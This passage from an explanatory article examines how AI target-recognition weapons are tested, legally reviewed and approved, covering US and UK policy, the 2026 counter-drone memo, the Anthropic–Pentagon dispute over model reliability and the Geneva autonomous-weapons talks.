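- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only equipment as targets
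- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, with the same limit on targets
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

A new air-defence battery built like the Patriot would probably qualify for the exemption for weapons that defend bases, even though the Patriot has some of the best-documented fatal misclassifications. The short time crews have during a missile attack is a poor reason to skip a review that takes place years earlier. A better argument for the exemption is that armies have long experience with such weapons and an operator can stop them. But experience with the Patriot before 2003 included warnings about misclassified aircraft, and those warnings did not reach the crews.

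An exempt weapon still needs testing and a legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for "urgent military need", and the directive sets no time limit on the waiver.

### The update ordered in June 2026

The June order to update the directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), set a 90-day deadline of about 3 September and also calls for annual reviews. No updated directive appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the procedure. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. Congress may also set its own requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved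 rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

The memorandum emphasizes speed, but it also requires military AI to be both reliable and robust, and defines the two separately. A reliable system performs as required "under given conditions", while a robust one maintains a level of performance outside its intended conditions. A classifier that works in summer and fails in snow could be reliable but not robust. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days, until about 3 October, to submit standard test methods for AI in national security, but it allows them to be classified and does not require publication in every case.

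### The British approach

The British counterpart is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to military AI generally, so it would also cover a British drone whose image model only recommends targets, whereas the American senior review depends mainly on whether a person selects the target. JSP 936 covers systems from planning to disposal and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI.

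Each approach has a gap. Under the American policy, a semi-autonomous weapon can avoid senior review even if its operator approves nearly everything the model recommends. A policy based on the use of AI may give less attention to hand-written rules like the one that mislabelled the Tornado, even though errors in such rules can kill people in the same way.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Lawyers who conduct these reviews ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that its users cannot direct it at a military objective or limit its effects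 as the law requires.

The last question is hard to answer for a weapon that uses a classifier. To know whether users can direct our hypothetical drone at tanks, the lawyers need to know what else it will attack, which they learn from the engineers' tests. If those tests included no buses, the lawyers will write their opinion without knowing whether the drone would attack one.

Some critics argue that target recognition by deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, can't pass such a review at all. The law requires the lawyers to judge how the weapon will behave in its expected use. But nobody can predict a deep network's errors in new conditions by reading its parameters, and tests cover only the conditions that testers chose. The critics conclude that the lawyers don't have enough information to make that judgement.

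A classifier's error rate can change abruptly, as it did when Shaya tested a radar network in new scenes. Defenders of these weapons can reply that a legal review has never required certainty, and lawyers do approve unguided shells, which scatter around the aim point. But lawyers approve them because artillery crews know roughly how far the shells scatter, and that distance follows from physics and changes fairly predictably with range and wind.

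The critics' argument is strong against a drone that may search any town in any season, but weaker against one that attacks only large warships in an area of open sea that patrols have checked for civilian vessels. Testers can cover most of what the second drone will encounter. Lawyers could approve it with written limits on where and when commanders may use it. Because a commander could ignore those limits, engineers should build them into the weapon where they can.

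### The counter-drone memo

On 28 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed a memo to speed up approval of weapons and other equipment used against drones. Some of this equipment uses classifiers to tell drones from birds, balloons and aircraft.

The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the official announcement, gives the main changes:

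- After one safety review of a system, no service may order another for the same configuration and use case, unless a material change brings a new risk.
- Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information.
- Officials should give interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests support a low or manageable risk.

The announcement also says the memo does not change the rules on when troops may use these systems or authorise anyone to compromise safety.

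Much depends on what counts as the same use case. If a gun's classifier passed its review at a desert base and the army moves the gun to a coastal base with gulls and light aircraft, the error rate may change even though the software and hardware are identical. Reviewers could treat the gulls as a material change, but the announcement does not say whether they must.

According to ExecutiveGov, equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive legal review. Such a sensor may still supply the label that triggers a weapon. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. The public summaries mention no such requirement for approvals, so an official with doubts has a reason to approve.

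Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that, under a version dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", and completed legal reviews go to the Pentagon's lawyers through the task force's own legal adviser.

### When delay costs lives

People can die while a defensive weapon awaits approval. In March 2026, a drone got past the defences at Port Shuaiba and killed six American soldiers, and other bases remain exposed every month they go without a better defence. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesman for the task force, who said the memo treats "administrative delay as risk". *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes a Government Accountability Office study that found testing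 problems do delay weapons. Supporters of faster approval also point to rivals. Good Morning America (2026) quotes an expert who says Russia introduces military AI faster because it worries much less about civilians.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, calls speed without proper testing "a catastrophe waiting to happen", according to PureSource News, an anonymous site. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* reports that on 9 February 2026, customs personnel at Fort Bliss, Texas, fired a military laser at metallic party balloons that they took for drug cartels' drones. Nobody had coordinated the test with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then temporarily closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. It is unclear from the account whether software labelled the balloons as drones, so the incident shows how an unfamiliar setting and poor coordination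 can cause trouble, but it isn't evidence about a classifier.

How long to test a system at a site before using it there depends on what could go wrong at that site. Suppose drone attacks on a base kill three people a month on average, and a new system would prevent half of those deaths. Delaying the system for a two-month local trial would result in three more deaths on average (3 × 0.5 × 2). If the trial has a 1 in 20 chance of exposing a fault that would otherwise bring down an airliner with 150 people aboard, it would prevent 7.5 deaths on average, and the delay is worth it. At a remote outpost where the worst fault would kill four people, the same trial would prevent only 0.2 deaths on average, fewer than the delay would cause.

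An interim approval with restrictions can avoid much of this loss. The base could start using the new system immediately and have an operator with access to flight schedules approve each shot while the trial runs.

Under an agreement that five US departments announced in November, the FAA will assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems in civilian airspace, and it can restrict flights if it sees a risk. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) quotes Hegseth as saying work on the southern border had shown that lasers "can be deployed rapidly and safely alongside civilian aviation". He may have been referring to tests done after the February incident, but that incident is a reason to ask for their results.

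### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell out with the Pentagon in 2026, partly over how reliable a model must be before it controls a weapon. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a February statement that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, accepted that fully autonomous ones might be critical to national defence, and offered to help the Pentagon improve their reliability. The company also refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans.

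The Pentagon replied that it wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes and had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. The administration then cancelled Anthropic's federal contracts and called the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic filed two lawsuits. PureSource News reports that the National Security Agency nevertheless received a waiver to use one of Anthropic's models. The president later ordered agencies, in NSPM-11, to ensure that no company can block or disable AI systems that the armed forces depend on.

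Neither side said it wanted to field a fully autonomous weapon with these models at the time, so they were closer on weapons than the dispute suggests. They disagreed about who should decide when the models are ready. The government has a good argument that elected leaders and commanders should decide, because they answer for a war. But a manufacturer may know its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and a legal right to use a model in a weapon is not evidence of how often the model would pick the wrong target.

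Neither side gave the public much evidence on reliability. Amodei's statement gave no error rate for any weapon, and the Pentagon's assurance described a policy that the Pentagon can change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says the military revised its targeting doctrine in April to say that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both can be true, since the doctrine concerns future wars and the official was describing current practice.

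The dispute is about large general-purpose models, so it provides little direct evidence about the small image models on drones. These small models can run without a data link and have a much narrower task, but they need the same kind of proof before anyone lets them choose targets.

### The Geneva conference

International rules could eventually make some of these tests legally required. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, held a review conference in Geneva. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding. A News reports that the parties did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although the UN secretary-general had wanted one finished by the end of 2026.

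The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the result a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee the month before. The ICRC wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest.

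In its 2021 position, the Red Cross described unpredictable weapons as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The word "sufficiently" is open to interpretation. Most image models would fail if someone must be able to explain each label. If testers must instead be able to predict the error rate where the army will use the weapon, a drone limited to warships in a cleared stretch of sea might pass, but the same kind of model used over a town probably would not. Anyone drafting a ban would also need to decide how much testing is enough and whether a state must show the results to anyone else.
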